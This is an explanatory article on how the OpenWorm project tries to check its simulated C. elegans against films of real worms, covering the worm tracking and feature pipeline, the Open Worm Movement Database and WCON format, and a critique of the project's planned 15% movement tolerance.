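# How OpenWorm checks its simulated worm against real worms: the movement validation toolbox and the Open Worm Movement Database

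## What does OpenWorm simulate, and how is a worm's movement measured?

OpenWorm is a volunteer project to build a computer simulation of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long that lives in soil and eats bacteria. The project began in 2011 and publishes all its code. By 2018, more than 90 people in 16 countries had contributed, without any central source of funding (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018, *OpenWorm*). The developers want the virtual worm's simulated nerves to drive its simulated muscles and make it move. To check whether it moves like a living worm, they adopted the methods biologists use to measure worms' movement from film.

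*C. elegans* is well suited to simulation because biologists know its anatomy cell by cell. The adult hermaphrodite has 959 body cells, 302 of them neurons, and electron microscopists have mapped the connections between those neurons. Four bands of muscle run the length of the body. The worm crawls by contracting the bands on its back and belly sides in turn, which sends a wave of bends along its body. On a plate of agar jelly it lies on its left or right side, so a camera overhead captures the whole wave, and two dimensions are nearly enough to describe the movement.

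*The OpenWorm Project* (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2015) sets out two long-term aims. The first is to reproduce the behaviour of the unmutated worm in a variety of environments, closely enough to be "statistically indistinguishable" from recordings of real worms in similar conditions. The second is to model the animal's biology faithfully. Films of movement can directly test only the first aim. The project's first milestone was much narrower. It was a crawling gait produced by electrically accurate muscle cells and checked against experimental data.

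### From neurons to a moving outline

The simulation starts with c302, OpenWorm's program for generating models of the worm's nervous system. A user chooses which neurons to include and how much detail to give them, and c302 writes out the network for a neural simulator to run. In the simplest version, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. More detailed versions include ion channels, the pores that control the voltage across a cell's membrane, and the most detailed also include the neuron's branching shape. OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026), a design document for the neural circuit, makes a version with ion channels and graded synapses the default. Graded synapses pass a signal continuously instead of in separate spikes, which is closer to how the worm's neurons communicate.

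In *c302*, Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) used the program to generate a forward crawl. Their network had 39 neurons and 96 muscle cells and ran for five simulated seconds. Waves of activity travelled down the muscles from head to tail, as they do in a crawling worm, but the modellers built in much of this pattern by hand. They fed a steady current into the neurons that command forward movement, and rhythmic pulses into the first motor neurons and the head muscles. They also added an extra link between neighbouring motor neurons to stand in for the worm's sense of its own bending, and assumed which synapses excite and which inhibit. The run is therefore evidence that a circuit like this can carry a rhythm down the body, but it provides little evidence about where a real worm's rhythm comes from.

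The next link is calcium. When a motor neuron excites a muscle cell, calcium builds up inside the cell, and the simulation converts the calcium level into a pull. OpenWorm's *DD003* (2026), the corresponding document for muscles, specifies a straight-line rule:

activation = min(1, calcium level ÷ calcium level at full contraction)

force = activation × maximum force

A muscle with half the full-contraction level of calcium therefore pulls at half strength. The force of a real muscle also depends on its length and how fast it is shortening. The document leaves both out because earlier modelling reproduced the worm's locomotion without them.

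These forces act on a body inside Sibernetic, OpenWorm's physics engine. Sibernetic represents both the worm and its surroundings as particles that push and pull on their neighbours, a method called smoothed particle hydrodynamics. OpenWorm's documentation now puts the particle count at roughly 100,000. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, describe the body as an elastic, watertight shell around pressurised liquid, with 95 muscles that can contract. When muscles on one side shorten, the shell bends towards that side and the surrounding liquid or gel resists. If these contractions travel along the body in a wave, the body should move.

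The simulation produces an outline of the worm's body as it bends and shifts over time, which film of a real worm also shows. In the version that Sarma and colleagues describe, signals ran only from c302 to Sibernetic, so the body's posture and its contact with the world had no effect on the neurons. They also judged that the model was not yet detailed enough for biological research.

### From film to skeleton

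Biologists used to score worm movement by eye, sorting mutants under labels such as "coiler", "sluggish" and "loopy". In *An imaging system for standardized quantitative analysis of C. elegans behavior* (2004), Feng, Cronin and colleagues argued that these labels were too imprecise to establish how alike two mutants are. Their system used a microscope that automatically followed a single worm, and software that reduced each recording to 144 numbers. William Schafer, the paper's senior author, later led the group in Cambridge, UK, that built the system's successor, which OpenWorm relies on.

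*A database of Caenorhabditis elegans behavioral phenotypes* (Yemini, Jucikas and colleagues, 2013) describes 9,203 short videos of 305 worm strains, filmed with that successor. The team summarised the videos in 702 measures and compared each strain with controls from N2, the standard laboratory wild type. The recordings later went into the public Open Worm Movement Database, and OpenWorm's volunteers rewrote the analysis code in Python. The fullest account of the method is a doctoral thesis by one of the team, *An online database for behavioural phenotypes of the nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (Jucikas, 2013).

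Each video shows one young adult hermaphrodite for 15 minutes at 20 to 30 frames a second, after the worm has had half an hour to settle on the plate. A worm soon crawls out of view at the magnification needed to measure posture, so the tracker moves its camera and lamp to follow it. The plate stays still to avoid disturbing the worm. The lamp is red because shorter wavelengths can make worms flee.

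The software then works through the film frame by frame:

1. It picks a brightness threshold that separates the worm from the background, and takes the largest connected patch as the worm.
2. It traces the edge of that patch to get the outline, and finds the head and tail as the two sharp ends.
3. It draws the midline between the two sides of the outline and reduces it to 49 evenly spread points. This row of points is the skeleton.
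4. It adds the camera's position at that moment, which turns positions in the image into positions on the plate.

There are 49 points because each of the worm's four muscle bands has about 24 muscles along its length. This gives two points per muscle and one exactly in the middle.

Jucikas reports that 79% of frames yielded a usable worm. In the rest, the computer had dropped the frame, the camera was moving, or the software could not detect the worm's shape. The software can also confuse the head with the tail. It identifies the head as the end that is brighter and swings more from side to side, and in a check of 133 videos it was right in about 96% of frames. A person marked the belly side of every worm by eye.

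### From skeleton to features

A feature is one measured quantity of shape or movement. The software computes four families of features from the worm's outline and skeleton.

| Family | Examples | One definition |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | length, width, area | Length: the skeleton's length, converted from pixels to microns |
| Posture | bends, wave amplitude, coils | Bend: the change in the skeleton's direction at a point, 0° in a straight worm |
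| Locomotion | speed, reversals, sharp turns, nose movements | Omega turn: a bend of over 30° that passes from head to tail |
| Path | range, curvature, dwelling | Range: the midbody's distance from the centre of the worm's whole path |

Midbody speed shows how the arithmetic goes. The midbody is the middle third of the worm, skeleton points 17 to 33. The software averages the positions of those 17 points to get a single centre, finds that centre in an earlier and a later frame, and divides the distance between the two by the time between the frames:

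speed = √[(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)²] ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

Suppose the centre lies at x = 2.00 mm, y = 3.00 mm in one frame, and at x = 2.08 mm, y = 3.06 mm half a second later. It has moved 0.08 mm along x and 0.06 mm along y, which is 0.10 mm, or 100 microns, in a straight line. The speed is 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200 microns per second. The software records it as positive if the movement is towards the head and negative if it is towards the tail. It normally measures midbody speed over half a second, but can extend this to a second when frames are missing.

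The software also uses speed to calculate other features. It labels a worm as moving forward when the worm travels at 5% of its length per second or faster for more than half a second and covers at least 5% of its length in that time. For a worm one millimetre long, the speed threshold is 50 microns per second, so the worm in the example qualifies if it keeps going. A worm moving at less than 2.5% of its length per second counts as paused. The software doesn't label speeds between the two thresholds, because the team preferred a gap to a doubtful label.

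Some definitions depend on camera footage, so they don't apply directly to a simulation. When a worm curls up and touches itself, the software can't trace its midline. It therefore records a coil when consecutive frames are unreadable for more than a fifth of a second because the head or tail is hidden or the outline is badly lopsided. A simulation that supplies body coordinates directly has no unreadable frames, so counting its coils would require rendering it as video or defining a coil another way.

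The software records one value per frame for each feature, then condenses these values into summary statistics. It averages them over the whole film and separately over the forward, backward and paused stretches, and it splits many features by direction, such as bends towards the back and towards the belly. For events such as reversals, it records how often they happen, how long they last and how much time passes between them. Together, these variants make up the 702 measures.

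### Comparing a strain with N2

The comparison uses each worm's mean for each measure over its film. On average, a strain had 24 usable films and its control group had 63 films of N2 worms, all recorded within a week of the strain's own. The team matched dates this closely because speed, body length and several other features of N2 worms changed with the month and the hour of the day, across 1,218 recordings made over three years. The hourly change is probably due to growth, since young adults lengthen by about 1% an hour. The monthly change may come from temperature or humidity.

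For most measures, Jucikas reports a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks the worms from both groups together, from lowest to highest, and calculates how often chance alone would split the ranks so unevenly between the groups. The test doesn't require the values to follow a bell curve, and none of the 702 measures did across the N2 recordings. When a measure existed in only one group, for instance because a mutant never reversed, the team used Fisher's exact test, which compares how many worms in each group showed the behaviour at all.

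Testing 702 measures in 329 groups requires about 231,000 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce over 11,000 "significant" results if no group differed from N2. The team therefore converted each p-value into a q-value to control the false discovery rate. With a cut-off of q = 0.05, about 5% of the differences that pass should be false positives.

By this standard every group differed from N2 on at least one measure, and a second method, which tested all the measures together, gave the same result. Of these groups, 305 were strains and the other 24 were N2 worms sorted by the hour, weekday or month of filming. If the thesis's results are taken at face value, even ordinary wild-type worms filmed at a particular time of day are statistically distinguishable from wild-type worms in general.

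This is a problem for OpenWorm's behavioural aim as worded. If real N2 worms can fail to be "statistically indistinguishable" from N2, a simulated worm can hardly be held to that standard across all 702 measures. The result also depends on how many worms are tested. Jucikas calculates that 20 worms give a better than 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, which is 53 microns per second for forward speed. A test with a handful of worms could miss a sizeable error, while one with thousands would detect even a trivial one. To be usable, the aim has to specify which features count, which worms are the controls, and how large a difference is tolerable.

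The comparison also has to stay within what the films cover, which is a lone young adult crawling undisturbed on agar at about 22 °C, on a patch of bacteria some 8 mm across. A full test would need worms under many kinds of stimulus, a limit Szigeti and colleagues acknowledged early on. Sibernetic can also place its worm in liquid, but a real worm swims with faster bends and a longer wave than it uses to crawl on agar, so a swimming simulation should not match these films. The c302 crawling example lasts five simulated seconds, which is enough to compute a speed or a bend angle, but measuring a reversal rate or a range on the plate takes minutes of movement.

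## What is in the Open Worm Movement Database, and how can others use it?

To compare a simulated worm with real ones, a modeller needs recordings of real worms in a format a program can read. Worm films are large and hard to search, and many laboratories write their own analysis software with its own file layout. *An open-source platform for analyzing and sharing worm-behavior data* (2018), a two-page letter in *Nature Methods*, announced a set of tools to address these problems. Its first author, Avelino Javer, and last author, André Brown, worked at the MRC London Institute of Medical Sciences. The University of Groningen's catalogue entry for the database, by Javer, Currie and colleagues (2018), lists 14 creators. They include Currie, Lee and Hokanson, who each co-wrote a paper on OpenWorm, and Yemini, Grundy and Schafer, who had worked on the original recordings.

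Behavioural-Genomics' *behaviour-platform*, the web page Brown's group keeps for the project, divides the project into a tracker, a database and a file format.

The Tierpsy Tracker software turns video into skeletons and features. Older trackers either followed one worm closely with a motorised camera or stage, or recorded many worms at once in less detail. Tierpsy can measure the posture of each worm in a high-resolution video of several worms. A viewing program overlays the computed outline and skeleton on the video so that a person can check them frame by frame.

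The database consists of recordings on Zenodo, a public repository for research data, and a separate website for searching them. Zenodo gives each upload a DOI, a permanent identifier that researchers can cite. OpenWorm's *Worm Movement Database* (2016), the code behind the search site, lets users filter the recordings by ranges of average feature values and download the matches. A modeller could therefore look for real worms that move at the same speed as a simulated one, regardless of their genes.

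The third part, Worm tracker Commons Object Notation (WCON), is a text format for exchanging tracks between laboratories and programs.

### One recording, field by field

Each recording has its own Zenodo page. OpenWorm's *N2 Schafer Lab N2 (Bristol, UK)* (2017) describes a single wild-type worm:

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| strain | N2 | The standard wild type; the gene and allele fields have no entry |
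| timestamp | 28 February 2013, 12:03:17 | The start of the film |
| sex, stage | hermaphrodite, adult | |
| ventral_side | clockwise | Where the belly lies, going round the outline from the head |
| media | NGM agar, low peptone | The jelly the worm crawls on |
| arena | petri, 35, away | A 35 mm dish with its surface facing away from the camera, which films through the agar |
| food | OP50 | A strain of the bacterium *E. coli* |
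| habituation | 30m wait | Time on the plate before filming |
| who, lab | Laura Grundy, Schafer laboratory | The experimenter and the place |
| protocol | Yemini et al. | The published method |
| software | Tierpsy, with the exact code version | The program that produced the skeletons |
| total time | 898.967 s | Just under 15 minutes |
| frames per second | 30.03 | |
| micrometres per pixel | 4.32763 | A worm 1 mm long spans about 231 pixels |
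| segmented skeletons | 26,673 | Frames in which Tierpsy found a midline |

The page also links to a YouTube preview and offers three files totalling 303.4 MB, one of which is a zipped WCON file. Behavioural-Genomics describes the collection as containing fairly raw data for reanalysis, feature values over time, and summary "fingerprints" of each worm.

The software entry matters when comparing results. The Schafer laboratory made this film in 2013 for its own analysis code, but the skeletons on Zenodo come from a later run of Tierpsy, so a feature in these files may not have the same definition as the similarly named measure in the 2013 study.

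The last few entries can be used to estimate the share of frames in which Tierpsy found a skeleton. At 30.03 frames a second, the film should contain about 26,996 frames, which makes the share 98.8%. The same calculation gives 97.7% for OpenWorm's *NY119 flp-4(yn35)* (2017), a recording of a worm with a mutation in the gene *flp-4*. Both figures are well above the 79% of usable frames that Jucikas reported for the original software, but two films are too few to establish a general improvement.

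The mutant's record has the same experimenter, food, dish and waiting time as the N2 record, as a fair comparison requires. But the camera ran at 24.04 frames a second and each pixel covered 4.84 microns. A movement of ten pixels is 48 microns in the mutant's film and 43 in the N2 film, so a user has to convert both to microns before comparing them. The labels also need care, because the mutation is "yn35" in the record's title and "yu35" in its file name.

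Neither record lists temperature, humidity or age in hours, although WCON has fields for all of them. These factors are the likely causes of the drift in N2 behaviour that Jucikas found, and without their values a user can match worms only by date and time of day.

### A track in WCON

WCON is a restricted form of JSON, a common way of writing structured data as text, so ordinary JSON software can open it. This invented fragment records the moving worm from the speed calculation in the previous section, with three points along its body:

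```
{
  "units": {"t": "s", "x": "mm", "y": "mm"},
  "metadata": {"strain": "N2", "food": "OP50"},
  "data": {
    "id": "1",
    "t": [0.0, 0.5],
    "x": [[1.70, 2.00, 2.30], [1.78, 2.08, 2.38]],
    "y": [[3.10, 3.00, 3.10], [3.16, 3.06, 3.16]]
  }
}
```

- **units** gives the unit of every quantity, here seconds and millimetres. The format requires it.
- **metadata** holds the conditions of the experiment. It is optional.
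- **data** holds the tracks, and the format requires it too. A film of several worms has a list of entries here.
- **id** identifies the worm, as text even when it is a number.
- **t** lists the times, in increasing order.
- **x** and **y** hold one inner list for each time, with the coordinates of the points along the worm's midline. In the Schafer laboratory's format each inner list would have 49 numbers. A tracker that sees the worm only as a dot can give a single number instead.

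*WCON format*, OpenWorm's specification, leaves out a standard "speed" feature because the term can mean the movement of the head, the midbody or the whole worm's centre, measured from frame to frame or over a longer window. Laboratories instead put their own features under a tag that begins with "@" and identifies the laboratory. Programs that don't recognise the tag skip it.

WCON makes positions comparable between laboratories, but not features such as speed. Two groups that both report a speed may have measured different things, so it is safer to recompute it from the coordinates with one program. The same applies to simulated worms, whose movement data OpenWorm planned to export in this format.

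WCON readers exist for Python, MATLAB, Scala and R. The Python and Scala versions can behave differently. According to the notes to the Python package, OpenWorm's *Worm tracker Commons Object Notation*, users should trust the Scala version when it isn't obvious which is right. The format is also used outside this database. OpenWorm's *owmeta movement*, a tool for cataloguing movement data, includes instructions for WCON files from CeMEE, a separate dataset on Zenodo.

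### How many features does it take to tell worms apart?

The collection also let its developers test which measurements are worth making. In *Powerful and interpretable behavioural features for quantitative phenotyping of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Javer, Ripoll-Sánchez and Brown (2018) took recordings of 11,406 worms from 358 strains and tried to identify each worm's strain from its shape and movement. Some strains were mutants with altered nerves, muscles or body shape, and others descended from wild worms collected around the world.

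They began with 16 basic features and expanded them in four steps:

1. They measured any feature that belongs to a part of the body, such as curvature, separately at the head, neck, midbody, hips and tail.
2. They added the rate at which each feature changes.
3. They computed each version over the whole film, and again over only the forward, backward and paused stretches.
4. They summarised each result by its 10th percentile, its median and its 90th percentile.

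For curvature, this gives 5 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 120 values. Further variants divide a feature by the worm's length, or ignore whether a bend is towards the back or the belly. The full set has 4,083 values, and each can be described in words. For example, one is the 90th percentile of tail curvature while the worm moves forwards, regardless of the direction of the bend.

Javer and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on 80% of the worms in each strain and tested it on the other 20%. They then repeatedly dropped the features whose removal hurt its performance least and retrained it on the rest. They did all this ten times with different random groups of worms. Guessing evenly among the 358 strains would have been right 0.28% of the time.

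| Features | Number used | Strain correctly identified | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features, at their best | 1,024 | 56.21% | 201 |
| Yemini and colleagues' features, at their best | 256 | 47.82% | 171 |
| Hand-picked list | 16 | 28.67% | 103 |
| Shorter hand-picked list | 8 | 20.37% | 73 |

The multiples of chance overstate how well all four lists perform, because some strains have more films than others. If the set included all 1,218 N2 recordings that Jucikas analysed, a program that always answered "N2" would be right for about 11% of worms, and 20.37% would be a much more modest result by comparison.

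The classifier identified about one worm in five using eight features, and more than one in two using 1,024. The short list therefore misses much of what distinguishes one strain from another, and a simulation could match N2 on all eight features but still move like a mutant. The eight features are body length, midbody width, the curvature of the head and of the hips, how quickly each of those curvatures changes, the share of time spent paused, and how often the worm pauses. None directly measures crawling speed or reversals. A modeller also sets a simulated worm's length and width, so a match on those two is not evidence of realistic behaviour.

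Shorter lists may still be useful. Telling one strain from N2 is much easier than sorting worms into 358 strains, so a handful of features may be enough. A shorter list also means fewer statistical tests to correct for. Javer and colleagues recommend 256 features for classification and offer the lists of 8 and 16 for exploratory work.

Different random groups of worms produced almost the same accuracy from different features, because many features carry the same information, so their results don't identify one correct list. They could drop the distinction between back and belly, the scaling by body length and the features based on "eigenworms" (a few standard shapes that add up to almost any posture) with no detectable loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell significantly when they removed either the rates of change or the split into forward, backward and paused movement. A test that compared only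 a worm's typical postures would therefore leave out useful evidence.

Features chosen using only the wild strains did worse at identifying mutants, probably because mutants differ in ways that wild worms don't. A simulated worm may also go wrong in ways that no living worm does, so features chosen to tell living strains apart could miss the error. Javer and colleagues proposed their features as a starting point for validating simulations built from the worm's connectome, but they didn't test a simulation.

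### Availability and use in 2025 and 2026

The Zenodo collection is still the safest way to get the data. The N2 record described above was online in August 2026. It is unclear whether the search site works in 2026. OpenWorm last changed the site's code in November 2022, and *Omnipose*, a 2022 paper on software that outlines cells in images, describes the database as "inaccessible at the time of writing". Its developers instead got their worm footage from *Data for WormPose*, a collection for another image-analysis program, which includes several of the database's videos. The last change to OpenWorm's *Tracker Commons* (2015), which holds the WCON specification and its software, dates from March 2025 or later.

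Tierpsy is still in regular use. O'Brien, Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *High-throughput behavioural phenotyping of 25 C. elegans disease models including patient-specific mutations*, used it to compare 25 mutant strains with N2. They filmed young adults in 96-well plates for 16 minutes, with blue light in the middle six minutes. They extracted 2,763 features from each of three stages (before, during and after the blue light), or 8,289 in all. Of the 25 strains, 22 differed from N2 on more than 1,000 features. The team cautions that these are not 1,000 separate defects, since a worm that is slower will differ on hundreds of speed features. The same caution would apply to a count of the features on which a simulated worm fails to match real worms.

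Most of Tierpsy's critics have built alternatives to it. In *Track-A-Worm 2.0*, Vedantham, Niu and colleagues (2025) complain that Tierpsy is hard to install, can't tell a worm's back from its belly and, without a motorised stage, often can't follow one worm for long. They also report that Worm Tracker 2.0, the Schafer laboratory's older single-worm tracker, is no longer available.

Guisnet and Hendricks (2026), in *Large vision model framework for automated C. elegans analysis*, ran Tierpsy on 114 one-minute films of wild-type worms. It produced features throughout the recording for only 76.3% of them, although on average detection failed for only 2% of a recording. Most of the gaps were short, but even a short gap can leave out a tight coil or a turn. The films were a hard test because each worm filled only a small part of a wide, low-resolution picture.

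At least one group has used recordings from the platform to judge a simulated worm. In *Behavioural Classification in C. elegans*, Antonic, Scholz and colleagues (2025) combined N2 tracks from the 2018 platform with tracks from a second study. They reduced each worm to a moving point and divided its movement into states, such as crawling and sharp turns. Their simulated worm switched between these states at rates taken from the real tracks. One version used six states defined by hand, and the other used five found by a clustering algorithm.

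Within each state, the simulated speeds and turns closely matched the real ones, as expected, because the team had fitted them to the same tracks. The distance the worms travelled was a better test. The team measured the straight-line distance between a worm's positions at two times, squared it, and averaged the result for each time gap. By this measure, both versions tended to travel less far than the real worms, but the one with five states came closer. The paper gives 1,800 seconds as the minimum track length for this comparison. The Schafer laboratory's films last about 900 seconds, so if the stated minimum is right, the real worms in this comparison came from elsewhere.

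### The limits of the recordings

Like the original films, the recordings in Javer and colleagues' study show only young adults crawling on agar with food. The database as a whole is somewhat more varied. OpenWorm's *OW940 zgIs128[P(dat-1)::alpha-Synuclein::YFP]* (2018), for example, is a different team's recording of a worm in the last larval stage, from a strain that makes a human protein linked to Parkinson's disease. But the dish, agar and food match those in the N2 record.

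Food alone changes behaviour a good deal. Antonic and colleagues note that feeding worms spend most of their time paused. Worms without food search nearby at first and later range more widely, while the feeding worms in the team's tracking data showed no such change over time. A simulated worm that crawls steadily forward could therefore match these N2 recordings poorly and better match a worm that has been without food for some time.

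To study how worms respond to a stimulus, Javer and colleagues made a separate set of recordings of 11 strains in which blue light activates particular neurons. They filmed each worm undisturbed for seven minutes, then gave it five five-second flashes and one 90-second flash. Averaging over a whole film would have obscured the reactions, so they aligned the films by the time of each flash. After the short flashes, five of the 11 strains behaved measurably differently from controls raised without the chemical that makes the neurons light-sensitive. A modeller could run the same test on a simulation with named neurons by activating the corresponding cells and checking whether the simulated body reacts in the same way.

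## How does the toolbox compare a simulated worm with real ones, and has it done so?

OpenWorm's analysis toolbox is meant to take the same measurements from a simulated worm as from a filmed one. Volunteers wrote the code that measures filmed worms between 2013 and 2020. In early 2026 the link from the simulation to that code was planned but not built, and there is no known published score for how closely the simulated worm's movement matches that of N2.

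### From MATLAB to Python

OpenWorm's volunteers created the toolbox by translating SegWorm, Eviatar Yemini's MATLAB program for the Schafer laboratory's films, into Python. They first called it movement_validation. OpenWorm's *DD021* (2026), a design document for the toolbox, dates the start of this work to 2014, but the code's GitHub repository, OpenWorm's *open-worm-analysis-toolbox* (2013), goes back to September 2013. An early introduction to the code, OpenWorm's *movement_validation*, described it as "only about 50% complete". The project renamed it open-worm-analysis-toolbox in 2015. A download page for the package, piwheels' *open_worm_analysis_toolbox* (2016), lists four releases between April 2016 and August 2018. The last change to the code before the 2026 plans was on 16 January 2020.

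OpenWorm's toolbox, *open_worm_analysis_toolbox*, computes the Schafer laboratory's features and compares a worm with a control group. The example in the package returns a p-value and a q-value from the same Wilcoxon test that Jucikas used. A simulated worm would have gone through the same procedure as if it were one more strain.

The volunteers also checked their translation. The file list of OpenWorm's *open worm analysis toolbox* includes a folder called "Schafer_validation", which has two reports comparing features for N2 worms filmed in June 2015. This kind of check, which confirms that code computes what it should, is usually called verification, despite the folder's name. Validation means checking a model's output against experimental data, so the toolbox needs a simulated worm to do it.

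### From particles to a comparison

*DD021* sets out the route a simulated worm would take:

1. Sibernetic saves the positions of its particles in its own text format.
2. A converter finds the midline of the body and reduces it to a skeleton of 49 points.
3. The converter saves the skeletons and their times as a WCON file, in millimetres and seconds.
4. The toolbox loads the file into the same internal format it uses for a filmed worm, and works out the body's outline if the file doesn't include one.
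5. It computes the features.
6. It compares them with those of N2 and reports the simulated value, the real value and a pass or fail for each.

The converter in steps 2 and 3 did not exist when OpenWorm's developers wrote the plan in February 2026. The sample code calls a function to extract the skeleton but does not specify how that function should work. Because Sibernetic's body is three-dimensional and the films show a flat outline, the developers have to choose how to draw the midline through the particles. A different choice could change the bend angles even if the simulated worm moved the same way.

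The later steps were also incomplete. *DD021* describes a folder of code for reading WCON inside the toolbox, but the file list from December 2025 includes only a demonstration script for the format. The list also lacks the two scripts specified in the project's testing plan for comparing the worms and determining whether the simulation passes.

### The 80% target and automated tests

The project's first numerical goal, set out on the toolbox team's web page, *Movement Analysis*, was to correctly predict 80% of N2 behaviour in the Schafer laboratory's database. The developers planned to divide the recordings into a training set and a test set, tune the simulation on the training set, and compare its predictions with the test set.

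Keeping the sets apart matters because a model with enough adjustable settings can reproduce the data used to tune it without matching any other data. The page doesn't define "80% of behaviour", which could mean 80% of the features, 80% of the films, or an average accuracy of 80%. A simulation might meet one of these goals while falling far short of another.

OpenWorm also wanted to score its models automatically. *Unit testing, model validation, and biological simulation* (Sarma, Jacobs and colleagues, 2016) describes how the project adopted the software industry's practice of running many small tests whenever someone changes the code. An ordinary test checks for one right answer, such as the worm having 302 neurons. But a model's output rarely matches an experiment exactly, so the team compared the two using SciUnit, a Python package for testing scientific models.

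A SciUnit test contains the experimental data and uses a standard set of commands to get the matching output from the model. The same test works on any model that supports those commands, however its code is written. SciUnit then calculates a score for how well the model's output agrees with the data, and developers can set a threshold that turns the score into a pass or fail.

The paper's worked example tests a model of EGL-19, a calcium channel. The test applies a series of voltages, records the peak current at each, and compares the resulting curve with published measurements. The model failed, and the plot showed the developers where the two curves differed.

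Developers can also write a test before the model can pass it and mark it as an expected failure. The share of tests that pass then measures progress. A crawling test of this kind could have recorded how far each new version of the simulation was from N2.

In *Towards systematic, data-driven validation of a collaborative, multi-scale model of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Gerkin, Jarvis and Crook (2018) describe using SciUnit to validate OpenWorm's models at every scale, from the parts of a cell to behaviour. The tests would run continuously as the models changed, and the results would appear on a public web page.

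### What OpenWorm has measured

None of this work is known to have produced a score for the simulated worm's movement. The 2016 example concerns an ion channel, and the abstract of Gerkin and colleagues' paper describes the testing method without giving a result for behaviour. OpenWorm's news page has a film of five simulated seconds from the project's software, but no comparison with recordings of real worms. A score could still exist in less prominent work from 2018, such as David Lung's thesis or Gerkin's conference abstract on the same tests.

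Papers from 2018 also suggest that the model was not ready for a full behavioural test. Sarma and colleagues judged it too coarse for biological research, and Gleeson and colleagues wrote in the c302 paper that the level of detail needed to reproduce the worm's behaviour "has yet to be determined".

OpenWorm's own web pages conflict on whether validation has happened. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the crawling simulation as "validated against Schafer lab kinematics", meaning the laboratory's measurements of movement. It gives no figures, and the same page lists repairing the toolbox among the project's current priorities. OpenWorm's testing plan, *DD010* (2026), says developers run validation by hand before major releases, but also lists the movement test as blocked until the toolbox works. The manual checks may have been visual, or may have covered other parts of the model.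 Without a published result, there is no good reason to accept the FAQ's claim.

*DD010* describes one measured comparison, between two versions of Sibernetic. In a simple spring test, the developers predicted an oscillation lasting 0.36 milliseconds, but the older version produced one lasting 0.725 milliseconds. They then tuned the spring in the new version to match the older version's result. This is useful verification that the new code can reproduce the old code's behaviour in that test, but it involves no data from a worm.

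### Five metrics, each within 15%

*DD010* and *DD021* date from February 2026 and are part of a preview of the project's documentation. OpenWorm later renumbered the toolbox document from DD021 to DD017, so some pages use the new number. *DD010* covers cells and neural circuits as well as movement. For movement, it requires the simulation to come within 15% of the N2 average on speed, wavelength, frequency and amplitude, and to have the right gait. Code that failed could not enter the main version of the simulation.

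Unlike "statistically indistinguishable", this standard specifies the features and the size of error allowed, but OpenWorm has not settled the values to aim for. The ranges in *DD021* differ from the figures in OpenWorm's *How We Know It's Working*, a plain-language guide to the same tests:

| Metric | *DD021* | *How We Know It's Working* |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.20–0.30 mm/s | about 0.2 mm/s |
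| Wavelength of the body's bends | 0.5–0.8 mm | about 1.5 mm |
| Frequency of the bends | 0.3–0.6 per second | about 0.5 per second |
| Amplitude of the bends | 20–40 degrees | about 0.15 mm |
| Gait | crawling on agar | sinusoidal |

The guide's wavelength is about twice the top of the range in *DD021* and longer than the worm itself. One amplitude is an angle and the other is a distance, so they can't be compared without knowing the shape of the bend.

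A rough calculation suggests that the wavelength in *DD021* is more plausible for crawling than the guide's. A worm that crawled without slipping would move forward one wavelength with each wave, so its speed would be wavelength × frequency. The middle values in *DD021* give 0.65 × 0.45 = 0.29 mm/s, which falls inside the speed range in *DD021*. The guide's values give 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 mm/s, nearly four times the guide's stated speed, so a worm with those measurements would have to slip a great deal.

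A range also doesn't reliably show whether a simulation passes, because the rule is based on a percentage of the average. For example, a simulated speed of 0.22 mm/s would pass if the N2 average were 0.20 mm/s but fail if it were 0.30 mm/s.

### What the tolerance would accept

*DD021* includes a sample result with a simulated speed of 0.22 mm/s and a real one of 0.25:

(0.22 − 0.25) ÷ 0.25 = −12%

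In an example that only illustrates the report's format, the simulation is 12% too slow, so it passes. The numbers do not come from a test.

OpenWorm bases the tolerance on how much real worms differ. According to *DD010*, the standard deviation between N2 worms is typically 15–25% of the average for speed, amplitude and wavelength. Jucikas's figure for forward speed, 53 microns per second, is within that range, at 21% of 0.25 mm/s. The developers argue that once a model is within this variation, the data can't show that a closer match would be better, and that demanding one would fit the model to one particular animal.

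That argument treats the simulation as one worm among many. By the same standard, most real worms would fail. Suppose that each metric follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20%. The limit of 15% is then 0.75 standard deviations from the average, and about 55% of worms fall inside it. If the four numerical metrics were independent, the share passing all of them would be 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 9%. The result depends heavily on the spread:

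| Standard deviation between worms | Pass one metric | Pass four independent metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 68% | 22% |
| 20% | 55% | 9% |
| 25% | 45% | 4% |

A worm that bends faster will usually crawl faster, so the metrics are not fully independent and the true share of worms passing all four is probably higher. Even so, a typical N2 worm would have a good chance of failing a test meant to recognise N2.

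The same limit is loose for a group of worms, because individual differences largely cancel out in an average. The Schafer laboratory's control groups contained 63 worms on average. With a standard deviation of 20%, the averages of two groups that size would typically differ by chance by about 3.6% (one standard error, 20% × √(1/63 + 1/63)). A mutant strain whose average speed was 12% below N2's would be more than three standard errors away and would probably count as different from N2, but a simulation with the same 12% error would pass.

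The average already combines many animals, so the worry about copying one animal doesn't justify a wide margin around it. A wide margin may still be sensible for an early model, but that would be because the project is willing to accept errors of that size. To find out whether a simulation varies as real worms do, the developers would need to run it many times with different settings and compare the whole spread of results with the spread among real worms. *DD021* includes plans for charts of these spreads, but the pass mark uses only the averages.

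The result also depends on which real worms are used. The sample code in *DD021* loads a single N2 file. If that file has data from only one worm, the test would compare the simulation with an individual that may itself differ from the average by 20%.

*DD010* also has a looser rule that blocks a code change if the movement result gets worse by more than 15%. On its own, this rule would let errors build up. Three changes that each cut the worm's speed by 10% would all pass, but together they would make it 27% slower.

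Another weakness is that *DD010* plans only about five seconds of simulation for the movement test. At 0.5 bends per second, that is two or three waves, compared with about 450 in 15 minutes of continuous crawling. A standard frequency analysis of a five-second track has steps of 0.2 per second, which is too coarse to resolve a 15% difference from a typical frequency of 0.45 per second, or about 0.07. Timing the gaps between bends would be more precise if the wave were regular, but the average would still come from only two or three waves.

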